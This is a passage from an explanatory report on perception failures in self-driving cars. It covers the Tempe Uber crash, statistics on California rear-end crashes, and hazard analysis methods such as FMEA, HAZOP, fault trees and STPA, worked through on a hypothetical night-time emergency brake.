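The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so the missed detections raised the share of runs with a collision from roughly 1% to 5% or 6%.

The effects behind these averages varied widely. The odds rose sixfold when the module hid or invented the first car in the queue, but fell to about a quarter of the baseline when it hid or invented the third. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotations to the left made no significant difference. The longer delay tripled the odds, and the shorter one had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the layout of the scene, in which all the traffic came from the left.

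They also varied how often the errors occurred. For an intermittent error, the module drew a random number in every 14.5-millisecond cycle. For a permanent error, it drew one at the start of the run, and the error then either lasted to the end or never appeared. The probability of an error on each draw ranged from 1% to 50%. Permanent errors raised the odds of a collision 3.9 times and intermittent ones 2.3 times. But the five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five of the runs with a "permanent error" contained no error at all. An error that is actually present therefore probably raises the odds by more than these figures. The researchers recommend that future studies count activations.

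The same arithmetic casts doubt on their second measure, the smallest distance to another car. It averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres less in the runs with permanent errors. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the average distance in that 18% would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the entire baseline average. Something besides the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures seem more reliable, because at an error probability of 1% the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline.

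The ranking is specific to this junction and a simple controller. Missed detections do the most damage there because the car has to detect traffic in order to give way to it. On a motorway, with another vehicle close behind, a phantom detection might be worse.

### The crash in Tempe

In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the system detected the victim in time but kept changing its classification of her. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road outside a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the NTSB's summary. KPBS (2019) reported that the car combined radar, lidar and a camera.

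The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 40 mph (18 m/s), the car was 100 metres away, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it within 23 metres. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes NTSB findings that the system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

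The software's classification of the woman changed several times, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. The news site Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels, which conflicts with the NTSB's wording. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the software reset its tracking each time the label changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. After a reset, the tracker has only one position and cannot compute a speed from it, so a person walking steadily across the road can pass for a stationary object.

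At 1.5 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the system planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. Moments later, it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car had about 21 metres left, slightly less than it needed to stop. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow down. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

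The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, so perception is only part of the explanation. The sensors had supplied the data the system needed, but the labels kept changing, the tracker discarded its history each time, and, according to Smart Cities Dive, the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the tracker had kept its history, the changing labels might have done little harm.

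Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The company knew the exact scenario by then, so this claim is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different one.

### Rear-end crashes in California

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (Cummings, 2026) divides the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories: possible false detections (50%), unexpected actions by others (33%), missed detections (10%) and planning mistakes (7%). Mary Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy pilot.

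Cummings uses reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The reports describe the collision but do not include the car's object list, so she infers a false detection when a self-driving car brakes hard and another vehicle hits it from behind. The word "possible" reflects that inference. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, her underlying study covered more than 200 crashes at three companies over two years, and the cars in question had stopped abruptly for no apparent reason.

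A car may have a reason for braking that isn't apparent from a report. Smart Cities Dive describes three cases in which Cruise robotaxis braked hard because a road user was approaching fast from behind, and each was then hit. Those cars had detected something real and reacted badly to it, which is a planning problem. The other categories are not clear-cut either. Cummings places a 2023 crash in San Francisco under unexpected actions by others, because a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and the second part of the crash involved a missed detection, as the car failed to detect her underneath it and dragged her for about six metres.

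Cummings finds the 50% worrying because, she writes, other vehicles hit human drivers from behind in only around 30% of crashes. She cites Goodall (2021), *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, who states that rear-end collisions make up 32.3% of all US crashes. If her figure comes from there, it includes rear-end collisions whether the driver was in front or behind, so the share of a driver's crashes in which another vehicle hits them from behind should be lower, perhaps half as high.

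A crash type's share of all crashes also rises when other types become rarer. The IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Suppose a fleet has 32 crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100, and half of the 32, or 16, are hits from behind. Human drivers would have 30 such crashes if their share were 30%, but only 15 if it were 15%, so comparing shares doesn't show which group is hit from behind more often.

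Goodall compared rates per mile instead. He took the automated cars' crashes from California's records for October 2014 to March 2020. For human drivers, he used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 people in their own cars and also captured minor bumps that nobody would report. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, and the human drivers 3.6 times. Part of this gap comes from where the cars drove. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was 7.6. Waymo, which drove mostly in such districts, had a rate of 10.4, which was not significantly different. Cruise, which tested in central San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but Goodall had hardly any human data from streets that dense.

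Goodall found the clearest difference among cars that had already stopped, with 8.9 hits per million miles for automated cars and 0.6 for human drivers. For moving cars on comparable streets, the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against sudden braking for phantoms as the explanation for the excess, since other drivers should then mostly hit automated cars that are still moving. However, a car that brakes for a phantom may have stopped by the time someone hits it. Goodall suspects that automated cars stop when and where other drivers do not expect it, such as before turning right at a red light. False detections remain a plausible cause of some of Cruise's crashes, because its cars were stationary in only 30% of them, compared with 79% for Waymo.

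Goodall's data end three years before the crashes Cummings classifies, and the software had changed by then. Even so, half is better read as an upper limit for this category than as a measured share. False detections occur, but only the cars' own recordings could show how many of these crashes were caused by them.

### What an average score leaves out

Missed detections raised the odds of a collision the most in the simulation, but they account for only 10% of the California crashes. These results are compatible because Nascimento and colleagues injected each error with the same set of probabilities, whereas developers can lower the detection threshold to avoid misses and accept more false detections in return. Missed and false detections also differ in their consequences. Goodall notes that the vast majority of crashes involving automated cars happen at low speed and cause minimal damage,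 while a missed pedestrian can die. An accuracy score that adds up wrong boxes gives both errors a similar weight. It also treats the first and third cars in the queue at the junction alike, although hiding one is far more dangerous than hiding the other.

Errors also tend to cluster in unusual scenes, which barely affect an average. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 is pushing a bicycle, and a network detects 96% of other pedestrians but only 20% of these. Its overall detection rate is 0.995 × 96% + 0.005 × 20%, or 95.6%. If developers fixed the problem completely, the rate would rise to 96.0%, a change that could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between two test sets.

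A per-frame score also doesn't show how long an error lasts. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a network that missed 5% of pedestrians in each frame would miss the same person in ten successive frames with a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But successive frames are almost identical, so whatever caused a miss in one frame is usually still there in the next. Two networks could both score 95% on a test with 1,000 pedestrians, each visible in 20 frames, even if one misses each pedestrian in just one frame, which a tracker can easily bridge, while the other detects 950 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the remaining 50.

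## How do engineers find failure modes in advance?

Engineers can look for failure modes before a system exists by working through a description of it and writing down how each piece could go wrong. The methods differ mainly in their starting point, which may be a part, a step of development, a piece of data, an accident or a control decision.

A hypothetical emergency brake shows what difference this makes. It uses a single camera to detect pedestrians at night, in a car that travels at up to 80 km/h on unlit country roads and more slowly through villages. A network looks for pedestrians in each image, and a tracker accepts a pedestrian after three detections in a row. Ordinary code then estimates the time to collision, and a controller applies the brakes. Suppose half a second passes between the first detection and full braking, and the car then slows down at 7 m/s². From a speed *v* in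 metres per second, it stops within this many metres:

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/14

The car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 46 metres from 80 km/h. If the system first detects a pedestrian in the car's lane at a shorter distance, the car will hit them unless the driver or the pedestrian reacts.

### One part at a time

In an FMEA, a team goes through a system part by part, identifying what each part does and how it could fail to do it. Suppliers to both European and North American carmakers long had to rate the same failure using two different sets of tables, so the German car industry association VDA and its American counterpart AIAG published a joint handbook in 2019. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) outlines the handbook's seven steps, in which the team plans the analysis, breaks the system into parts, assigns functions to them, links each failure to its causes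 and effects, rates the risk, chooses actions and documents the result. Companies can start from a baseline FMEA that includes lessons from earlier products.

For the night-time brake, some rows might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the road ahead | Part of the image is blurred | Dirt on the windscreen | System misses a pedestrian in that part | Wiper sweeps the area in front of the camera | Measure detection distance through dirty glass |
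| Detect pedestrians | Network misses a pedestrian | Few training images of people in dark clothing | Car does not brake | Test on labelled night images | Collect more such images and report their detection rate separately |
| Detect pedestrians | Network reports a pedestrian who is not there | Reflective post resembles a person | Car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may hit it | Tracker waits for three detections | Add images of such posts to the training data |
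| Estimate distance | Distance is too large | Camera tilted after a windscreen replacement | Car brakes late | Workshop calibration | Compare the camera's angle with the horizon while driving |
| Request braking in time | Request arrives late | Hot processor slows down | Car brakes late | Timer reports overruns | Measure the longest delay in a hot car |
| Warn the driver | Chime sounds without a reason | Shadow briefly resembles a person | Driver is annoyed | Test drives | Require a higher confidence score for the chime |

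Whether an event counts as a failure mode or a cause depends on the level of the analysis. A team that studies the whole braking system lists "car does not brake" as the failure mode and the missed pedestrian as its cause. A team that studies only the network lists the missed pedestrian as the failure mode and the lack of training images as its cause. The two tables can be combined only if both teams describe the miss in the same way.

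In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table, a row for a tilted camera is much more useful than a row for missed pedestrians. A camera can tilt in only a few directions, and engineers can calculate how each tilt changes the estimated distance. A neural network may miss a pedestrian because of clothing, posture, an umbrella, a parked car that hides the legs, or a combination of these, and nobody can derive a complete list of causes from the network's parameters. FMEA also considers failures one at a time. A slightly dirty windscreen and a slightly long exposure may each be harmless, so neither is rated as serious, although together they could hide a person.

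A standard list of failure types helps the team avoid gaps. The 2019 handbook has seven: a function may be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, added "early" and examined which types suit the output of a learned component. In their analysis, a continuous output such as distance can be excessive, but a class such as "pedestrian" cannot be excessive or slightly degraded, because it is either right or wrong. They analyse the two outputs separately because the distance can be right when the class is wrong.

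A correct output that arrives late is harder to classify. Campean and colleagues note that a short delay may count as an intermittent function and a long one as no function at all. A team that chooses between these by looking at the consequences confuses failure modes with effects, which can bias its judgement. They therefore expect the specification to define beforehand how delays of different lengths are classified. For the brake, a delay of up to 0.1 seconds might be acceptable, while anything above 0.3 seconds might count as a loss of function.

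They tried the extended list on a cruise control system that reads speed-limit signs, and the categories fitted. This test, which they call a preliminary validation, shows that the list is usable, but not that it helps teams find more failures.

### Which row comes first?

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so teams need a way to rank them. For decades, they multiplied three scores from 1 to 10 to get a risk priority number (RPN):

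RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity describes the worst effect, and occurrence describes how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection describes how well the planned tests would reveal the problem before the car goes on sale, not how well the car detects pedestrians. A high detection score means the tests would probably miss the problem.

Suppose the team rates a missed pedestrian in dark clothing as deadly (10), fairly rare (3) and likely to show up in its night tests (2). The RPN is 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. The needless chime is a nuisance (4), but it happens more often (5) and is harder to provoke in a test (4), so its RPN is 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A team that fixed problems in order of RPN, highest first, would fix the chime before the missed pedestrian.

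The formula treats ranks as if they were quantities. A failure with an occurrence score of 6 is not necessarily twice as frequent as one with a score of 3, and a good detection score can offset a severity score that represents death. Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures scored 10 × 8 × 3 and 3 × 8 × 10. Both come to 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second causes at most a minor annoyance.

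The industry knew about this weakness. According to Quality Digest, older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In its manual, AIAG (2008) advised against using the RPN as the primary measure of risk. According to both VDA QMC and AIAG, the 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with the "action priority". The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its FMEA standard, J1739.

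Action priority removes the faulty arithmetic but still relies on the team's scores. A severity of 10 does not guarantee a high priority, because low scores for occurrence and detection can lower it. The priority of the missed pedestrian therefore depends on whether "3" is the right score for occurrence. The team can check the score for a door hinge against warranty claims, but it has no such record for a new network, and obtaining one is difficult.

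The handbook also added a supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response, which covers failures while a customer is driving. For this analysis, SAE's standard has criteria for how often a failure occurs and how well the vehicle monitors itself. For example, if dirt builds up on the windscreen at night, the team assesses whether the car will detect it in time to respond safely.

### Analysing development instead of the network

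The row on missed pedestrians lists a lack of training images as the cause, which is a mistake in how developers built the network. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) focus their whole analysis on such mistakes. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving technology for lorries. They borrow the process FMEA, which factories use to examine each step of production, and apply it to machine learning by treating network development as a production process.

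Schmitt and colleagues divide the development pipeline into eleven steps and supply a table of typical failures, causes and good practices for each. Developers request, collect, import, validate and preprocess data. They then train, tune and analyse the model, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback from its use. The team doing the analysis adds its own scores and actions to each table.

Many entries apply easily to the night-time brake. A data request may leave out rainy nights. Collection may take so long that the season changes, so that a network trained on images of bare winter trees is used in summer, when the trees have leaves. A test set may come from the same drives as the training set, in which case the network scores well on images of people that are nearly identical to those it was trained on.

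One preprocessing failure in the template is incorrect scaling, which can distort relationships in the data. Suppose the camera measures a pedestrian at a brightness of 40 and the background at 20, and the software scales each image so that its brightest point becomes 255. If the brightest point is a road sign at 400, the pedestrian ends up at 26 and the background at 13. If it is an oncoming headlight at 4,000, they end up at 3 and 1. The pedestrian is still in the image, but a difference of two levels can disappear in the camera's noise.

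The completed row would then read as follows:

| Column | Entry for the night-time brake |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guideword | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Scaling by the brightest point compresses dark areas |
| Effect | Network misses pedestrians near oncoming headlights |
| Practice in the template | Automate feature engineering |
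| Additional action | Scale dark and bright areas separately, and test images with headlights as a group |

The suggested practice fits the problem badly. Feature engineering means choosing or computing the quantities that a model receives, and an automated tool could consistently apply the wrong scaling to images. In another row for the same step, the suggested practice for inadequate feature engineering is to document all transformations. This helps developers trace the mistake later but does not prevent it, so the template is more useful for raising questions than for choosing remedies.

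There is no evidence yet that the method makes networks safer, and Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work. They argue that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies but apply them only when a model performs poorly, and that a table would make them consider every step beforehand. This is plausible, but they report no project in which a team used the table to find something it would otherwise have missed.

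The method would need two changes before engineers could use it for an emergency brake. Its template ranks rows by risk priority number (RPN), which the car industry's handbook dropped six years earlier. Its eleven steps also place deployment on live data before validation, which is acceptable only if "deployment" means use in a test vehicle. A team could follow every practice and still train a network that misses people with umbrellas, so the method cannot replace an analysis of the finished product.

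### Guidewords

In the 1970s, chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find dangerous deviations in their plants. They combined a parameter such as flow or pressure with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and asked what "no flow" or "reverse flow" would do. By working through the guidewords, a team has to consider deviations that nobody would have raised unprompted.

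Molloy and McDermid of the University of York adapted the guidewords to perception. An earlier version for software had simplified the guidewords on the assumption that data consist of plain values. Camera images are much richer, so the two researchers returned to the original list. They apply the guidewords to the information that perception passes to the planner. For each deviation, the team records the hazard, driving situation, consequences and causes, and derives a safety requirement.

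Applied to the brake, the guidewords give:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause at night | Consequence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | System does not report a pedestrian | Dark clothing outside the headlight beam | Car does not brake | Detect people in dark clothing at 46 metres or more |
| More | System reports four people instead of two | Reflections in a shop window | Car may brake for nothing | Reject people who appear behind a wall or window |
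| Less | System reports two people out of three | Bodies overlap | Often none, if it reports the nearest person | Always keep the nearest person |
| Other than | System reports a person with a bicycle as a post | Only the reflectors are visible | Planner expects no movement | Brake for any object in the lane, whatever its class |
| Reverse | Pedestrian seems to walk away from the lane | Noisy positions in a faint image | Car brakes late or not at all | Do not rule out danger from a single speed estimate |
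| Late | System first reports the person at 30 metres | Faint image | Car hits the person at about 55 km/h after braking from 80 | Limit the delay at each speed |
| Early | Car brakes for someone still on the pavement | Wrong estimate of position | Following driver is surprised | Brake only if the paths are likely to cross |
| Intermittent | Detection comes and goes | Person walks in and out of the light of street lamps | Tracker never gets three detections in a row | Let the tracker bridge short gaps |

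Some of these overlap. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that "no", "less" and "part of" all describe misses, and that experience may allow a shorter list.

A deviation is not always a hazard. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry, which they consider unlikely to be dangerous because the image would vanish as the car drove on. Another Tesla misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light. If a car slows down in response to that error, the driver behind has no reason to expect it. To judge whether a deviation is hazardous, analysts have to know what the vehicle does with the information.

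Even impossible deviations can lead to a useful requirement. Applying "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead gives a negative number, which a forward-facing sensor cannot measure, so the software should reject the value as an error. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The York table covers what perception might report wrongly, but the team has to supply the physical causes. An earlier project, led by the Austrian Institute of Technology, started with the causes. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, divides the path of information from the scene to the computer into seven "locations": light sources, the medium (such as air or fog), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Together, the locations have 52 parameters, such as the intensity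 of a lamp or the texture of a surface.

The team combined every parameter with 17 guidewords. At least three people worked on each location and then compared results. The work took a year and produced 947 meaningful entries from 884 combinations, because one combination can have several meanings.

Several entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* apply directly to the brake. "No" light sources means the sensor produces only noise, which the algorithm may treat as a real image. "Less" means some areas are too faint, and "more" means the whole image is overexposed. Other combinations describe lamps that flicker 50 times a second, mirrored scenes that look real, and reflections inside the lens that resemble an object. An engineer could add each of these to the York table as a cause and write a test for it.

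The researchers also tested whether their hazards are hard for computers, using stereo vision, which calculates distance from two images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and searched three public datasets for them. They found 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes from Karlsruhe, and 57 and 34 in two collections of indoor scenes.

The experts then outlined the hazards in the images, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the same images. The share of wrong pixels in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times that in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had roughly the same error as the whole image, so the higher error came from the places the experts had chosen. KITTI lacks correct distances for many of the outlined pixels, so its results are less reliable.

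This is better evidence than exists for most hazard lists. It shows that experts with the checklist can recognise difficult areas, but they might have marked much the same areas without it, and no comparison group worked without the checklist. None of this measured pedestrian detection. In a follow-up with five datasets and nine algorithms, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* describes how the same approach led to WildDash, a dataset of street scenes built around such hazards.

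Guidewords can also cover the development process. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies them to the whole system, the life cycle of the learned component and the inside of the model. For the brake, "less" could mean fewer pedestrians in the output, fewer night images in the training data, or a weaker signal within the network. A team that works through all three levels can trace a missed pedestrian back to a decision about data.

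### Working backwards from an accident

To build a fault tree, engineers write the accident at the top and ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those events, and so on until they reach events they do not want to divide further. An OR gate connects events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate connects them when all of them have to occur.

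```
Car hits a pedestrian at night
└─ AND
   ├─ D: Driver does not brake in time
   └─ Emergency brake does not act in time
      └─ OR
         ├─ C: Camera delivers no image
         ├─ W: Dirt on the windscreen hides the pedestrian
         ├─ AND
         │  ├─ P: Pedestrian is dimly lit
         │  └─ N: Network misses dimly lit pedestrians
         ├─ T: Tracker confirms the pedestrian too late
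         └─ B: Brakes do not respond
```

Engineers can use the tree to find the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident, known as minimal cut sets. Here they are DC, DW, DPN, DT and DB. All five contain D, so an attentive driver could prevent the collision in each case. If engineers removed the driver, C, W, T or B alone would be enough to cause it.

*P* corresponds to the triggering condition and *N* to the functional insufficiency. The method fits learned components badly here. A camera failure is an event with a time and a frequency, but *N* is a permanent property of the network. *N* is also vague, because the network will detect some dimly lit people and miss others. Engineers could divide it further by clothing, posture and distance, but the branches would never be complete.

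*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes fault tree analysis as quantitative, since engineers can calculate the probability of the accident from those of the basic events. Finding these probabilities for a network is difficult. The calculation can also go wrong at an AND gate, where multiplying probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. Darkness makes both *D* and *P* more likely, so the driver and the camera may overlook the same pedestrian for the same reason. The diagram shows this common cause only if someone adds darkness as an event that feeds both branches.

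### A hazard in which nothing fails

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts diagram the people and systems that control the vehicle, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too early or too late. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might make any of these errors, including wrong information about the situation.

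Suppose the car also has automatic headlights, which switch from high beam to dipped beam when another car approaches. The network detects a person in dark clothing at 80 metres on high beam and at 40 metres on dipped beam. The brake has stopped the car in time in two tests. It needed 46 metres at 80 km/h on an empty road with high beam, and 21 metres at 50 km/h in a village with dipped beam.

Now the car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road, and another car approaches. The headlights dip, and the network detects a pedestrian at 40 metres. The car covers 11 metres before the brakes take full effect and has 29 metres left to brake. It hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h.

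No component has failed. The headlights protected the other driver from glare, the network reached its specified range, and the brakes applied their full force. The dangerous command is "brake", which came too late for the speed because the brake system receives no information about the headlights, and nothing lowers the speed when they dip. Setting 0.5*v* + *v*²/14 equal to 40 gives a speed of 20.4 m/s, or 73 km/h. The analysis therefore produces a new requirement that, on dipped beam, the car must either stay below 73 km/h or warn the driver that the brake system cannot always stop it in time.

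An FMEA team could also have found this hazard, but the FMEA table gives them little reason to look for it. Dipping is what the headlights are meant to do, so the team would be unlikely to list it as a failure mode. Molloy and McDermid note more generally that methods built around failures do not explicitly examine whether the intended function is safe.

The Tempe crash was similar in that Uber's tracker worked as programmed when it reset each time an object's label changed. Analysts can find such a hazard by asking what information the planner loses at each reset.

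STPA also has drawbacks. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* mentions an analysis that found more than 1,000 causal factors behind unsafe commands, each of which someone has to examine. Molloy and McDermid found the method limited where a driver and a system share control, as with an emergency brake, though they say engineers can extend its models to handle this. They prefer guidewords for perception because a camera and a network mainly pass on information and do not give commands.

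### What each method finds and misses

The night-time brake has so far produced a different kind of discovery with each method.

| Method | Starting point | Found in the example | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A part and its function | Tilted camera, slow processor | Combinations, and hazards in which nothing fails |
| ML FMEA | A step of development | Scaling that hides people near headlights | Weaknesses that remain after careful development |
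| York guidewords | Information passed to the planner | Flickering detection between street lamps | Physical causes that the team does not know |
| CV-HAZOP | Light on its way to the algorithm | Noise that looks like an image, flickering lamps | Whether the car's reaction is dangerous |
| Fault tree | One accident | Darkness that affects driver and camera alike | Accidents that nobody put at the top |
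| STPA | A command and its feedback | Dipped headlights that shorten the detection distance | Detailed errors inside the network |

In Molloy and McDermid's approach, engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle, then apply guidewords to perception once its architecture is settled, and finally examine individual components with FMEA. The hazards come first because whether a missed detection matters depends on the hazard it could contribute to. In the example, the network's test engineers would have recorded a pass, because only the whole-vehicle analysis shows that 40 metres is too short at 80 km/h.

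### Can analysts find what they cannot imagine?

These tables contain only the failure modes that somebody thought of. A team in a warm country may never consider that a bank of ploughed snow can hide a pedestrian's legs. Guidewords reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. According to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts' ability and teamwork. An analysis with too few guidewords may miss something relevant, but with too many, the number of combinations becomes unmanageable.

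ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Field data and automated search are two ways of discovering unknown scenarios.

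Engineers have already used field data to extend the methods. Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the classical guidewords because perception systems on the road had lost and regained objects. For the brake, developers could record every case in which the driver brakes hard while the system reports no pedestrian. Someone reviewing the images might then discover the bank of snow.

Such records can miss a dangerous failure when neither the driver nor the network notices it. If both overlook a pedestrian who steps back just in time, for example, nothing triggers a recording. Engineers also get the data only after cars have driven past real people.

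Engineers can use an automated search to find failures in simulation. They describe a scenario by parameters, such as a pedestrian's clothing, walking speed and position, and the brightness of oncoming headlights. A simulator calculates how close the car comes to the pedestrian, and an algorithm keeps changing the parameters to reduce that distance. Tian and colleagues used this kind of search to find the most harmful sensor faults in the Apollo self-driving system.

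Four parameters with ten values each give 10,000 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occurs at least once, which can take as few as 100 tests. But if a miss requires dark clothing, slow walking and bright headlights together, tests that cover every pair may not include that combination.

The search is also limited by what engineers imagine, though less severely. It can find combinations that no engineer would have tried, but it cannot vary a parameter that nobody put into the simulator. If the simulator has no snow banks, for example, the search will never test a pedestrian hidden behind one. Patel and colleagues describe a method that uses combinatorial testing and mention its dependence on expert knowledge as a remaining challenge. A simulator may also render dark scenes without the noise of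 a real camera, so that tests don't reveal missed detections that occur on the road.

Recorded data can also miss hazards that analysts have already identified. The KITTI dataset lacked about three-quarters of the hazards that experts considered relevant to stereo vision, and Zendel later found that many critical situations on the checklist did not appear in any of five datasets. A developer who relied on those datasets would have had no reason to test for the missing hazards.

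Engineers can estimate how many failure modes a team has overlooked with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the brake independently and find 60 and 50 failure modes, with 40 in common. The second team has found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all failure modes, there are 50 / (2/3) = 75 in total. Together, the teams have listed 70, so about five are missing. Zendel and colleagues had several people work through the same combinations separately, which produces the kind of data this estimate needs. But teams with the same training tend to find and overlook the same failure modes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what is missing too low.

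## How likely is a perception failure, and can testing show it?

Engineers who have listed the failure modes still need to know how often each one occurs. A claim such as "99.9% reliable" means little unless they say what they counted, because a car may process 36,000 images in an hour but meet only a few pedestrians.

### Frames, encounters, hours and miles

| Unit | What engineers count | Useful for | Drawback |
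|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Images or scans with an error | Comparing networks on the same recording | Ignores how long an error lasts |
| Encounter | Situations in which the car should have reacted and did not | Emergency braking | Leaves out how often such situations occur |
| Hour | Failures per hour of operation | Continuous tasks such as lane keeping | Depends on traffic and speed |
| Mile | Failures per mile driven | Comparison with accident statistics | Treats a motorway mile like a city mile |

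Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They count failures per encounter when a situation is brief and needs a reaction, and failures per hour when the system works continuously, for example while following a lorry. For brief situations, the calculation is:

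injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(failure in an encounter) × P(collision after a failure) × P(injury in a collision)

In one example with simplified numbers, a stopped car partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. Every failure to react leads to a collision, one collision in ten is fatal, and the developers accept one death per billion hours from this hazard. The highest acceptable probability of failing to react is then 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in two million encounters.

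Comparisons with human drivers also depend on what counts as a failure. The driver-assistance company Mobileye puts a human driver's average distance between failures at about 500,000 miles. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), by engineers from Intel and Mobileye, calculates a benchmark mean time between failures (MTBF) for German motorways. It divides 252.8 billion kilometres of driving by 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries, which gives one accident per 12.7 million kilometres (7.9 million miles), or about 130,000 hours at 100 km/h. That distance is almost sixteen times Mobileye's figure, presumably because the benchmark leaves out minor crashes and city streets.

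### Why frame error rates cannot be multiplied

If misses were independent from frame to frame, a network that misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame would almost never miss the same person ten times in a row. But if each miss is followed by another miss of the same person 90% of the time, the probability of ten in a row is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2%. At ten frames per second, the pedestrian goes undetected for one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

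Converting an hourly failure target into a per-frame target is just as misleading. Dividing 10⁻⁷ failures per hour by 36,000 frames per hour gives about 3 × 10⁻¹² failures per frame. That target is needlessly strict for isolated misses, which a tracker can bridge, and it does not limit how long a miss may last.

Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate in their model does not distinguish one long miss from many short ones. Over 1,000 frames, one miss that lasts 500 frames and 100 misses of five frames each both give an error rate of 0.5. At the five frames per second of their recordings, the car would overlook something for 100 seconds in the first case and for one second at a time in the second.

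Their experiment shows how much the error rate can depend on the unit counted. They ran a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and looked for misses that could cause a severe collision, assuming the vehicle ahead was standing still and the car was driving at the speed limit. They found three, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting frames gives 12.1 errors per hour, while counting separate misses gives 2.1.

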